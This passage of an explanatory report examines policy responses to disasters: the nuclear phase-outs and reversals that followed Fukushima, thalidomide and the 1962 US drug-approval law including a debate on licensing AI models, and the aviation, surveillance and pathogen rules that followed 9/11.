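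€3 billion a year ÷ €175 billion per accident ≈ 1.7 percent a year

By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), with two accidents as serious as Fukushima. Ten German reactors had closed by the end of 2017, and at the world's average rate their combined risk would have been:

10 reactors × 2 accidents ÷ 14,500 reactor-years ≈ 0.14 percent a year

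Germany's reactors would have had to be about 12 times as dangerous as the world average, or an accident there about 12 times as expensive as the one in Japan. The second could be true, since most of Fukushima's fallout blew out over the Pacific, whereas some German plants stood near large cities. Two accidents are also too few to give a reliable average.

A more serious problem is that the study overstates what Fukushima itself cost. Jarvis and colleagues compare the closures with a Germany in which the reactors kept running, but under the 2002 law several would have closed at about the same time anyway. Their figure is a fair estimate of the cost of doing without the reactors, but only part of that cost is due to the accident. The study may also overstate the cost of carbon emissions, because the European Union caps total emissions from power stations, and extra German emissions may have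 forced cuts elsewhere. The cap does not help people who breathe the smoke, however, and deaths make up most of the estimated cost.

Germans may have supported the exit partly because the harm it caused was hard to see. Deschenes points out that nobody can easily trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) compares this with transport in France, where road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year but plane and train crashes cause more emotion because many people die at once.

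### Higher bills and cold homes in Japan

Japan replaced its reactors mostly with imported gas, coal and oil, and customers paid for the fuel. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, examined whether the higher electricity prices had caused deaths. Prices rose more in regions that had depended heavily on nuclear power, by as much as 38 percent in some, so the researchers could compare regions as well as years. Where prices rose, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

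A 2019 paper estimated that stopping the reactors contributed to about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities it studied, home to 28 percent of Japan's population. A newspaper had counted 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant. The paper concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

The comparison depends heavily on which deaths are counted. Fukushima prefecture has since recognised more than 2,300 deaths from the hardships that followed the disaster, although these include people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami. But the estimate for 21 cities leaves out most of the country, and a national total would be larger if people elsewhere reacted in the same way. The published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), makes the more cautious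 claim that higher prices reduced electricity use and raised deaths in very cold weather.

Two other objections suggest that the shutdown is to blame for less of this. The government was urging people to save electricity at the time, and some households may have turned down the heating for that reason. The price of imported fuel also depended on the world oil price and on the yen, which fell sharply from late 2012, so bills would have risen somewhat even with the reactors running. Even if the whole estimate is right, the government could have prevented many of these deaths by subsidising heating for old and poor people while the reactors stayed off.

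### Why no treaty followed

Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only nuclear accidents rated at level 7, the top of the international scale. Chernobyl led to two international conventions within five months. IAEA members responded to Fukushima by endorsing a nonbinding Action Plan on Nuclear Safety in September 2011, which asked countries to reassess their plants and invite international inspectors.

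The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, compares these and other disasters and argues that they tend to produce international agreements when the harm crosses borders, its cause is clear, a trusted institution already exists, and governments have compatible interests and a solution ready to adopt. Fukushima met some of these conditions as well as Chernobyl had. The source of the radiation was clear, and the IAEA was larger and more experienced than in 1986.

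The main difference from Chernobyl was where the harm fell. Japan's neighbours detected only tiny amounts of fallout from Fukushima, and did not have to destroy crops or slaughter livestock as some European countries had in 1986. Another reason, which The Option Space does not list, is that the most obvious treaties already existed. Japan was a party to the notification convention and reported the accident within hours. A new treaty would have had to deal with the safety of other countries' plants, and governments had always been reluctant to accept binding rules on that.

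In 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to make countries upgrade old reactors towards the standard of new ones. The United States and Russia, among others, opposed the amendment, and in February 2015 the members instead adopted a declaration with similar aims but no legal force. The European Union went further. In 2014, after testing every plant in its member states, it strengthened its binding law on nuclear safety. Its members already had shared courts and were used to making law together, and most of them were close enough to a neighbour's reactors for wind to carry fallout across the border.

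### Restarts and reversals

Several other governments turned against nuclear power after 2011, and several have since changed their minds. Deschenes names Belgium, Spain, Switzerland and South Korea as countries that planned to phase out nuclear power. Their plans had different origins, and Belgium's predated the accident by eight years.

| Country | Decision against nuclear power | What followed |
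|---|---|---|
| Belgium | A 2003 law set closure by 2025 | Agreed to run two reactors until 2035; parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025 |
| Switzerland | The government decided in 2011 to build no more; voters agreed in 2017 | The government proposed lifting the ban in August 2025 |
| Italy | Voters blocked a return to nuclear power in June 2011 | The cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 to allow new reactors |
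| South Korea | President Moon Jae-in announced a phase-out in 2017 | His successor abandoned it in 2022 |
| Spain | A 2019 plan set closures from 2027 to 2035 | Owners of the first plant due to close asked in 2025 for about three more years |
| Taiwan | The government elected in 2016 promised to close all reactors by 2025 | The last reactor stopped in May 2025; a referendum that August favoured a restart but missed the required number of votes |

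Governments changed course for reasons that had little to do with nuclear safety. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made imported gas expensive and unreliable, and a war in the Middle East added to the worry in 2026. Governments now had to weigh the danger of relying on imported fuel against the danger of a nuclear accident. Climate targets and forecasts of rising electricity use, partly from data centres, also favoured nuclear power.

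Japan's recovery shows that restarting reactors can be slow even when the government wants it. The first reactor to meet the new rules resumed commercial operation in September 2015, and 11 years later fewer than half of the 33 surviving reactors have followed. When Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa started up in January 2026, the analyst Filippo Pedretti told Insurance Journal (2026) that it marked "the end of the post-Fukushima nuclear stalemate", since the company responsible for Fukushima could now run a reactor again. Unit 7 at the same plant will not restart until 2029 or 2030, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026). The NRA refused another reactor, Tsuruga-2, in 2024. REI's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Targets from Impossible (2030) to Hardly Achievable (2040)* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the NRA also stopped reviewing two reactors at Hamaoka after their owner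 admitted to falsifying earthquake data.

Japan's energy plan of February 2025 calls for "maximum use" of nuclear power, with reactors supplying about 20 percent of electricity in fiscal year 2040, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan operable reactors, share of generation, under construction, CO2 mitigation* (2025). Even if Japan meets that target, the share will be smaller than it was in 2010.

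Germany has fewer options. It kept its last three reactors running for a few extra months during the gas shortage and closed them on 15 April 2023. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the nuclear exit a serious strategic mistake. But the owners do not want to restart the plants and have begun dismantling them, so a return to nuclear power would probably mean building new ones.

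## How did thalidomide lead to the rule that drugs must be proved to work?

The countries closest to Chernobyl did not react to it most strongly, and neither did the country thalidomide harmed most. West Germany, where the drug came from and harmed the most children, did not pass a law requiring proof that medicines work until 1976. The United States, where thalidomide never went on sale, passed one in October 1962, eleven months after doctors identified the drug as the cause of the birth defects. The American law also seems to address the wrong problem, because thalidomide worked well as a sedative but was unsafe.

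### Four years before doctors found the cause

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a non-addictive sedative. Doctors soon found that it also relieved nausea and prescribed it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. West Germans were taking a million doses a day in 1960, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

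Thalidomide damages an embryo if the mother takes it between about the 20th and 36th day after conception, when the limbs, eyes and ears are forming. More than 10,000 babies had severe defects, most famously hands or feet that grew almost directly from the shoulders or hips. As many as 40 percent of these babies died in infancy, and nobody knows how many pregnancies ended in miscarriage.

Several things made the cause of the birth defects hard to find. Women took the drug months before giving birth, and those who had taken a mild sedative for a few days had little reason to mention it. The drug also had different names in different countries, such as Contergan in Germany and Distaval in Britain. Researchers usually tested drugs on mice, which tolerate thalidomide better than rabbits or monkeys do. Vargesson notes that people still dispute what tests Grünenthal ran and when it learned of the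 danger.

An early published warning about thalidomide concerned its effects on nerves. Leslie Florence, a British doctor, wrote to the British Medical Journal that patients who had taken the drug for eight months or more had tingling feet and hands, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. In 1961, two other doctors independently linked it to birth defects. William McBride, in Australia, found malformations in about 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken it while pregnant, compared with the usual 1.5 percent, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*. Widukind Lenz, in Hamburg, asked the mothers of malformed babies what they had taken and announced his suspicion of the drug at a medical meeting in November. A newspaper reported this, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug within days.

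Doctors noticed the harm partly because the limb defects were otherwise very rare. A doctor might never see such a baby in a whole career, so two or three in a year stood out. If thalidomide had only made miscarriages more frequent, doctors could easily have missed the increase, because miscarriages are common.

### Frances Kelsey's sixty days

In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a month earlier. Under a 1938 law, companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and the FDA then had 60 days to object. Kelsey later recalled in The Independent that "if we forgot that the 60 days had elapsed", the company could start selling.

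Kelsey thought the company's claims "too glowing" for the studies behind them, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Doctors' reports on the drug read more like testimonials than clinical evidence, and the application included nothing on its long-term effects. Each time she asked for more data, the 60 days started again. A Merrell executive pressed her with telephone calls, letters and visits. Early in 1961 she read about the nerve damage, and she asked the company whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962.

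Kelsey did not know that thalidomide deformed babies when she first held up the application. She rejected it because the evidence was poor. The 1938 law worked only because she was paying attention, since a less stubborn reviewer could have let the drug through by doing nothing.

Some Americans took it anyway, because Merrell had given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors, who passed them to about 20,000 patients in what the company called clinical trials. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and the FDA later linked 17 births of deformed children to the drug. Distributing the tablets this way was largely legal. *Orphans in the Market* explains that a company could give an unapproved drug freely to qualified doctors if the label said it was for investigational use. Federal law did not require the doctors to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

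### A bill about prices

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and his main complaint was about prices. His bill would have forced companies to license patented drugs to competitors after three years. It would also have required proof that new drugs worked, because he believed companies charged high prices for new products that were no better than old ones.

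In June 1962, officials from the Kennedy administration and the industry presented an alternative to Kefauver's bill that left patents alone. Kefauver protested, the administration stopped supporting him, and most observers thought the bill was dead. On 15 July the Washington Post ran Morton Mintz's story about Frances Kelsey, the FDA "heroine" who had kept thalidomide off the market. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and both houses of Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously at the start of October.

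The story's timing was deliberate. In *Reputation and Power*, a 2010 history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter shows that Kefauver's own subcommittee leaked it to Mintz, who confirmed the details with the FDA, whose officials had helped draft the reform. According to a review of the book in Asterisk, Carpenter rejects the idea that catastrophe creates American drug policy and gives most of the credit to the FDA and its allies in Congress, who shaped how the public understood each crisis.

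He makes a similar argument about the 1938 law. The year before, a liquid medicine called elixir sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. Newspapers paid limited attention at first because most of the victims were African American men. Public sympathy grew after an official report highlighted the death of a young white girl, and the FDA got the power to approve drugs, which it had wanted for some time.

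Kefauver wanted proof that drugs worked even before the thalidomide disaster, because useless drugs wasted patients' money. Congress removed most of his bill's provisions on prices but kept that requirement, and the disaster won the bill enough votes to pass in 1962. The FDA also had a medical reason to want the requirement, because a reviewer can't judge whether a risk is acceptable without knowing what the patient gains. A drug that causes severe nausea may be worth taking for cancer but not for a cold. Carpenter finds that FDA reviewers were already weighing effectiveness in the 1950s, before they had clear authority to do so.

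His account explains the law's contents more convincingly than its timing. The same senator and agency had been promoting much the same reform in June, and it was failing. Thalidomide created the chance to pass a law, and the people who already had a bill decided what the law contained. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns more generally that histories of drug regulation built around one notorious drug tend to obscure the institutions that were already at work.

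### What the 1962 law changed

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | Automatic unless the FDA objected within 60 days | Only after the FDA approved the drug |
| Evidence | Safety | Safety and effectiveness, shown by "adequate and well-controlled" studies |
| Trials on patients | Companies could send unapproved drugs to doctors | Companies had to give the FDA their plans and earlier test results first |
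| Consent | No federal requirement | Doctors had to obtain it, with exceptions |
| Side effects after sale | No general duty to report | Companies had to report them to the FDA |

A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who take something else or nothing, so that researchers do not credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Some drug companies had begun running such trials before 1962, and the FDA made them the norm. In 1963 it divided testing into three phases, from small studies of safety to large comparisons of effectiveness. In 1970 it defined in detail what counted as a well-controlled study.

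The consent rule was weaker than it looks in the table. Doctors did not have to ask for consent if they thought asking was impractical or against the patient's interests.

The law also applied to drugs already on sale. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess products it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone. By 1984 the agency had dealt with 3,443 of them and judged 1,051, about 31 percent, ineffective. One was Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics that had sold very well. Its manufacturer, Upjohn, went to court to keep it on the market and lost in 1970.

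Critics of the law say it would not have stopped thalidomide. In an article excerpted as Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and the economist David Henderson argue that the FDA already had rules against unsafe drugs and that lawmakers used the tragedy as an excuse. They are right that requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped the drug, but they are wrong about the law as a whole. Its new controls on trials addressed the way thalidomide had reached 20,000 Americans. It also ended automatic approval, so safety no longer depended on a reviewer meeting a deadline.

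Regulators, not Congress, wrote the rule that deals most directly with birth defects, which requires testing drugs on several species of pregnant animal. Asterisk's review draws the same lesson from Carpenter, that the way the FDA used its new powers changed the industry more than the law's wording did.

### Britain and West Germany took different routes

Britain had no legal system for approving new drugs in 1961. In 1963 the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, and companies agreed not to sell any drug it had not cleared. The arrangement was voluntary, but the government was by far the largest buyer of medicines through the National Health Service, and companies kept to it. From 1964 doctors could report suspected side effects to the committee on a yellow card, a scheme that still exists. The Medicines Act of 1968 replaced the voluntary system with compulsory licences from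 1971.

West Germany's 1961 drug law, passed months before Lenz's announcement, only required companies to register new drugs. An amendment in 1964 required them to report their tests, and the 1976 law required approval. Grünenthal's managers stood trial from 1968 to 1970, when the court ended the case after the company had agreed to pay 100 million marks in compensation. Vargesson writes that nobody was successfully prosecuted over the disaster, and that Grünenthal apologised only in 2012, without admitting liability.

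The European Economic Community also adopted a directive in 1965 that required its members to authorise medicines before sale, but they took years to apply it fully. Thalidomide did the most harm in West Germany, but the country was not the first to act because it had no regulator that, like the FDA, was already asking for more power, and its parliament had just passed a drug law. Britain, where thalidomide also harmed hundreds of children, moved faster because officials and companies could agree to set up a committee without waiting for a statute.

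### Did the law cost patients new drugs?

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the American reform had reduced the number of new drugs. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active substance companies had not sold before. Using data from the years before 1962, he built an equation that predicted the yearly number of these drugs from the size of the prescription market and similar measures. He then used it to estimate how many would have appeared after 1962 without the law.

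about 40 new drugs a year predicted − about 16 a year observed ≈ 24 missing drugs a year

Peltzman then compared the benefits patients would have had from the missing drugs with the money they saved by not buying useless ones. He concluded that the law left patients worse off, by about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines. In his view, doctors already learned quickly which drugs did not work, so the FDA had little waste to prevent.

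But the decline had started before the law. The number of new drugs per year peaked at more than 60 in 1959 and had fallen below 30 in 1962, a year that was nearly over when Kennedy signed the amendments. Measured from 1962, the fall to 16 is about half as large as Peltzman's estimate. A single year is an unreliable baseline, though, and Carpenter's history suggests that FDA reviewers may already have become stricter in the late 1950s. If so, regulation also caused part of the earlier decline, though not through the 1962 law.

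Defenders of the law also argue that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told Congress that companies were still introducing significant new medicines about as often as before, and that the decline was mainly in minor variations on existing ones. But the FDA was rating drugs it had approved itself. Only a few important new drugs also came out each year, so a real decline would have been hard to detect.

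The review of older drugs gives the defenders some support. If doctors had avoided useless drugs as reliably as Peltzman thought, about a thousand ineffective products would probably not have stayed on the market until the FDA acted. But many of them were combinations or copies of older substances, and Peltzman was counting new substances, so the review does not refute him outright.

In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had similar science and many of the same companies. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain.

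sixfold fall in the United States ÷ threefold fall in Britain ≈ 2

On this estimate, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of discovering a new drug, and the rest of the decline came from causes common to both countries, such as easy discoveries running out. Britain had also begun to screen drugs by then, so the comparison may understate the total effect of regulation. The comparison is still better evidence than a forecast from American data alone, and it indicates that the law slowed the industry considerably, though less than Peltzman thought.

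The rule's drawbacks affected some patients more than others. Companies had little reason to pay for expensive trials of a drug that few people needed, and *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphan" drugs, which nobody would develop, to the period after 1962. Congress passed a law in 1983 to subsidise their development. During the 1970s, critics also complained of a "drug lag", because new medicines often reached European patients first.

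Strict rules can also help an industry in the long run. Asterisk's reviewer, who used to work at the FDA, credits the agency's standards with giving companies a shared definition of good evidence and says the drug lag is gone. In 2015, China began bringing its drug rules closer to the FDA's, and the Chinese share of global drug licensing deals has since risen from almost none to 26 percent. China was also investing heavily in research then, so the new rules may explain only part of the increase.

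### Small companies lost ground

Proving that a drug works costs small and large companies about the same. A large company can spread the cost of trials and specialist staff over many products, while a small one may have to recover it from a single drug.

Thomas examined the consequences in *Regulation and Firm Size* (RAND Journal of Economics, 1990), again using Britain for comparison. He found that FDA regulation sharply reduced the research productivity of smaller American companies but did much less harm to the largest. The large companies then faced fewer new competitors, and their additional sales more than made up for the research they lost.

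This is good evidence that safety regulation can consolidate an industry, and consolidation gives established companies a reason to accept rules they first opposed. The effect may change over time. Genentech, founded in 1976, and thousands of later biotechnology companies started small under the same law. Many of them discover a drug and then sell or license it to a large company that can afford the final trials.

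### Approving AI models as the FDA approves drugs

Hinton uses thalidomide to argue for an FDA-style regulator for AI. In a November 2026 Guardian interview, quoted in Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it*, he said that releasing a product and letting people sue afterwards had failed with thalidomide, and that technology companies wanted to treat AI the same way.

He had made the case a month earlier, after a closed briefing for American senators. Participants at the briefing raised the same idea, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). Hinton thought only a year or two might remain to prepare.

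His history fits West Germany, where the legal system dealt badly with the damage afterward. It does not quite fit the United States, which had required evidence of safety since 1938. Requiring approval before sale kept thalidomide off the American market, which supports the practice more strongly than he suggests, but the case also shows how much depends on the reviewer.

The European Union already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, try to make them fail, and report serious incidents, as Libnanews' *AI* explains. But the developers run this process themselves, whereas Hinton wants a separate authority to decide whether a model can go on sale.

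The main objection to requiring approval for AI is that it would be too slow and expensive. Alan Al-Qareh, an AI analyst interviewed in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي*, says that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while newer models make an AI model obsolete in about six months. A model that waited years for a licence would be outdated and would lose to models from countries without such rules. He adds that only the largest companies could pay for a process that costs up to $1 billion per drug. He would rather make developers buy insurance, so that insurers assess their models and charge more for dangerous ones.

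Thomas's findings support the worry about concentration, although a few large companies already build the most capable models, and a regulator could exempt everyone else. The figures for time and money are less persuasive, because most of the ten years and the billion dollars go on discovering drugs and waiting to see what happens to patients, not on the FDA's review. Tests of a model run on computers, and many take days or weeks. The FDA also authorised COVID-19 vaccines in record time when it told companies early what evidence it wanted.

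That evidence is harder to define for AI. In 1962 Congress could demand controlled trials because doctors already knew how to run them and each drug came with a stated dose, illness and group of patients. A general-purpose model has no single use, and a version that only writes text carries different risks from one that can operate other software. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours approval for frontier AI but recommends several preparatory steps before a government introduces it.

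Requiring approval only for sale would also miss harm that happens earlier. The American children whom thalidomide harmed were exposed before any FDA approval, in trials that the company ran almost as it liked, and Congress had to write separate rules for trials. An AI regulator that examined only finished models would likewise miss harm from models that developers are still testing or using themselves.

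## What did the 11 September attacks change in aviation, surveillance and research on dangerous pathogens?

Thalidomide and the failed reactors harmed people by accident, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 were deliberate and used aircraft that worked as designed. Nineteen members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist terrorist group, hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and crashed the fourth in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Millions of people watched on live television as the second plane hit. The FBI published the hijackers' names within three days.

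After the 11 September attacks, American officials asked who might misuse an airliner next. Hardly anyone proposed giving up airliners, whereas governments later questioned whether reactors were safe enough to keep after Fukushima. A week after the attacks, somebody began posting anthrax spores to news offices and then to senators, so officials also asked who might misuse a laboratory. The attacks also gave the government reasons to use some technologies more, because phone records might expose the next plot and a laboratory that could grow anthrax could also test vaccines against it.

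### Federal screeners and locked cockpits

Before the attacks, US airlines hired private companies to screen passengers. These companies employed about 16,200 screeners and gave X-ray operators about 12 hours of training. Only about 5 percent of checked bags were screened. Airlines taught crews to cooperate with hijackers, because earlier hijackers had usually wanted to land and negotiate.

In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to put federal screeners in all 429 commercial airports and until the end of 2002 to start screening every checked bag. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) reports that by then the TSA had hired 56,000 screeners, who each needed more than 100 hours of training.

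The Federal Aviation Administration gave airlines until April 2003 to fit cockpit doors that could resist bullets and forced entry. The security writer Bruce Schneier has long argued that only the stronger doors and passengers' new willingness to fight back made hijacking much harder. Passengers' behaviour changed within about an hour, without any law, because those on the fourth plane had heard about the others by phone. The doors also created a danger. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

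### How many passengers stayed away

American airlines flew 46.0 billion passenger-miles on domestic routes in August 2001 and 24.7 billion in September. (A passenger-mile is one paying passenger travelling one mile.) Ito and Lee (2003), in *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*, tried to separate the panic from any lasting loss. They used monthly data from 1986 to November 2003 and allowed for unemployment, the size of the labour force, fuel prices, the market share of low-cost airlines, the Iraq War and the SARS epidemic. They then estimated how far traffic fell short of what those conditions predicted:

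shortfall in month T ≈ 7.5 percent + 31 percent ÷ T²

T is 1 in September 2001, 2 in October and so on. In October the temporary part was already down to about 8 percent, and by February 2002 it was below 1 percent. The 7.5 percent showed no sign of shrinking over the 27 months they could observe. Average fares were also about 10 percent lower than the model predicted, so airlines lost revenue on both counts:

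1 − (0.926 × 0.90) ≈ 17 percent less revenue

Domestic traffic in the year to November 2003 was 7.9 percent below its peak before the attacks. Ito and Lee attribute about 94 percent of that fall (7.4 ÷ 7.9, using their rounded estimate) to the attacks and their aftermath. That share is probably too high, because their method attributes to the attacks any lasting change that began at about the same time and that the other variables don't capture. Companies had been cutting travel budgets since early 2001, after the collapse of internet shares, and the unemployment rate is a poor measure of how many executives still flew.

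The pattern by distance supports them, however. Between the year to June 2001 and the year to June 2003, passenger numbers fell by 26 percent on trips under 250 miles but by only about 1 percent on trips over 2,000 miles. Longer waits at the airport matter most to people who could drive instead. In the recession around the 1991 Gulf War, passenger numbers fell by 10.5 percent on the shortest trips and by roughly similar amounts at other distances.

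Ito and Lee acknowledge that they may have observed a slow recovery rather than a permanent loss. By 2004 American airlines carried more passengers than before the attacks, although traffic may still have been lower than it would have been without them. *The Impact of the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks* (2006), a briefing by IATA, the airlines' international association, describes the American loss as probably permanent. Worldwide, *Effects of Large-Scale Violent Events*, which covers 443 airlines, finds only a small effect on the industry as a whole.

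### The cost of checking bags

Blalock and his co-authors separated the effect of security from the effect of fear. The TSA introduced bag screening at different airports on different dates, so the researchers could compare airports that had started screening with airports that had not. They also compared passengers on the same flights, since those starting their journey had to have their bags screened and those changing planes did not.

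Bag screening reduced the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6 percent overall, about 9 percent at the 50 busiest airports, and about 16 percent on short trips from those airports. The number of connecting passengers did not fall, so a local recession or a change in schedules is unlikely to explain the result. Replacing private passenger screeners with federal ones had little effect, perhaps because the TSA also hired enough staff to keep the queues moving.

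Some of the people who stopped flying drove, and driving is more dangerous. The economists had estimated in earlier work that every million fewer boardings led to about 15 more road deaths. Each abandoned trip would have involved 2.7 boardings on average:

3.2 million trips × 2.7 boardings × 15 deaths per million boardings ≈ 129 deaths

That is about half the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. Blalock and colleagues also estimate that the airlines lost about $1.1 billion in revenue. They describe both figures, which cover the last three months of 2002, as rough. They appear to apply the 6 percent to the whole country's traffic for the whole quarter, but more than 150 airports had not begun screening bags by 19 November, and most of those started only at the end of December. The figures are therefore better estimates of the effect of a full quarter of screening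 than of what happened in that quarter. The effect probably shrank later, as airports moved the machines out of passengers' way.

None of this shows that screening was a mistake, because nobody knows how many bombs it kept off planes. But the road deaths, like the deaths from German air pollution after Fukushima, were hard to see because nobody could tell which drivers would otherwise have flown.

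### Did the attacks cause the airline mergers?

Eleven days after the attacks, Congress gave the airlines $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage. Even so, most of the large airlines went bankrupt over the next ten years, and by 2015 four companies carried about 80 percent of domestic passengers.

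| Event | Date | Main pressures at the time |
|---|---|---|
| American buys TWA | April 2001 | TWA's third bankruptcy |
| United and US Airways abandon a merger | July 2001 | Opposition from the Justice Department |
| US Airways, then United, file for bankruptcy | August and December 2002 | Lost passengers after the attacks, weak economy, low fares |
| Delta and Northwest file for bankruptcy | September 2005 | Fuel prices, low-cost rivals, pension costs |
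| US Airways merges with America West | September 2005 | US Airways' second bankruptcy |
| Delta merges with Northwest | 2008 | Record oil prices |
| United merges with Continental | 2010 | Recession after the financial crisis |
| American merges with US Airways | 2013 | American's bankruptcy in 2011 |

Airlines were already trying to merge before the attacks of September 2001. In *Air Travel Two Years After 9/11*, a commentary for the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, Poole writes that the industry was also sliding into recession in the months beforehand. He says the recession and the new security measures together forced an overdue change in how airlines did business, and that some airlines were still making money. Southwest, the largest low-cost airline, earned a profit every year.

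Ito and Lee estimate that a rise of ten percentage points in rival low-cost airlines' share of traffic goes with average fares about 9 percent lower. That is almost as large as the lasting fall in fares that they attribute to the attacks. Fuel became a serious problem for airlines later, when its price roughly quadrupled between 2001 and 2008.

The attacks were probably the main cause of the airline bankruptcies of 2002, which came soon after passenger numbers fell, when the airlines had little cash left. They contributed much less to the bankruptcies of 2005, and very little to the mergers from 2008 onwards. Government help may have slowed consolidation. The board that handled the loan guarantees approved only about $1.6 billion, but that included support for US Airways, which might otherwise have disappeared. It turned down United, which filed for bankruptcy a few days later.

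### Phone records in bulk

The USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 26 October 2001, widened the government's powers to watch suspects and search their records. Much of it had been proposed before the attacks, just as Kefauver's drug bill had been proposed before the disaster that led to its passage. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the Clinton administration had asked for wider wiretapping powers, but Congress had refused most of them.

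Section 215 of the act let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order the handover of any "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk since October 2001 on the president's secret order. In 2006 the government persuaded the court that Section 215 allowed this, arguing that everyone's records were relevant because a terrorist's might be among them.

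Phone companies sent the NSA daily lists of which numbers had called which, when, and for how long, but not what people said. An analyst would start from a suspicious number and look up every number in contact with it, then all of those numbers' contacts, and then the contacts of those. If each number had 75 contacts, one search could reach about 420,000 numbers:

75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875

The public learned of this in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents to journalists. The court had renewed the programme about every 90 days for seven years, but it did not write an opinion explaining its legal reasoning until August 2013, according to press reports collected by the privacy site PogoWasRight. Jim Sensenbrenner, the Republican who had introduced the PATRIOT Act in the House, said he had never meant it to allow such collection.

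Congress had set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to check counterterrorism programmes. In January 2014, the board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* concluded that the law did not authorise the programme and recommended ending it. Two of the five members disagreed with this reading of the law. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

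The government restricted the NSA's phone-records programme gradually. President Obama required a judge to approve each starting number, as a later PCLOB report describes, and cut the search from three steps to two. The programme was still running a year after the first report, according to Common Dreams (2015), a progressive news site. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to request them by specific number. The NSA stopped using this version by early 2019, after technical errors gave it records it had no right to, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020.

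Section 702, which Congress added to surveillance law in 2008, lets the NSA collect the emails and calls of foreigners abroad through American companies, including what Americans write to them. The number of targets reported by the government grew from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 268,000 in 2023. Congress renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

Surveillance would have expanded even without the attacks. Phone companies already kept the records for billing, storage was getting cheaper, and internet companies were learning to profit from personal data. The attacks seem to have made the expansion faster and more secret. Within six weeks Congress passed measures it had refused in 1996. The government began its most sweeping collection without telling the public, so for years voters and most legislators could not judge whether its results justified it.

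Snowden's leak was a kind of focusing event, but it had no obvious victims, and a database is harder to picture than a single case of abuse would have been. That may be one reason Congress ended the part of the surveillance that had shown few results and kept the part that officials could defend with examples.

### Anthrax in the post

The first anthrax letters were postmarked 18 September 2001. In all, 22 people caught anthrax and five died, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

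Before the attacks, the United States already had some controls on dangerous pathogens because of Larry Wayne Harris, who had ties to a white supremacist group. In 1995 Harris used a forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. Police found them unopened in his car's glove compartment. No law forbade him to own them, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. In response, a 1996 law required anyone who sent or received certain listed pathogens to register. Morse (2015), who describes these events in *Pathogen Security*, worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and co-chaired the committee that designed this response.

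The law did not cover laboratories that only kept pathogens they already had. When the FBI asked the CDC in 2001 for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax, the CDC could name only those that had shipped or received it since April 1997. The PATRIOT Act then made it a crime to possess a pathogen without a peaceful purpose. It also barred some people from handling listed pathogens, including convicted criminals, users of illegal drugs and most visitors from countries that the State Department had named as sponsors of terrorism. A 2002 law required every laboratory holding a listed pathogen to register, and required the FBI to check everyone with access.

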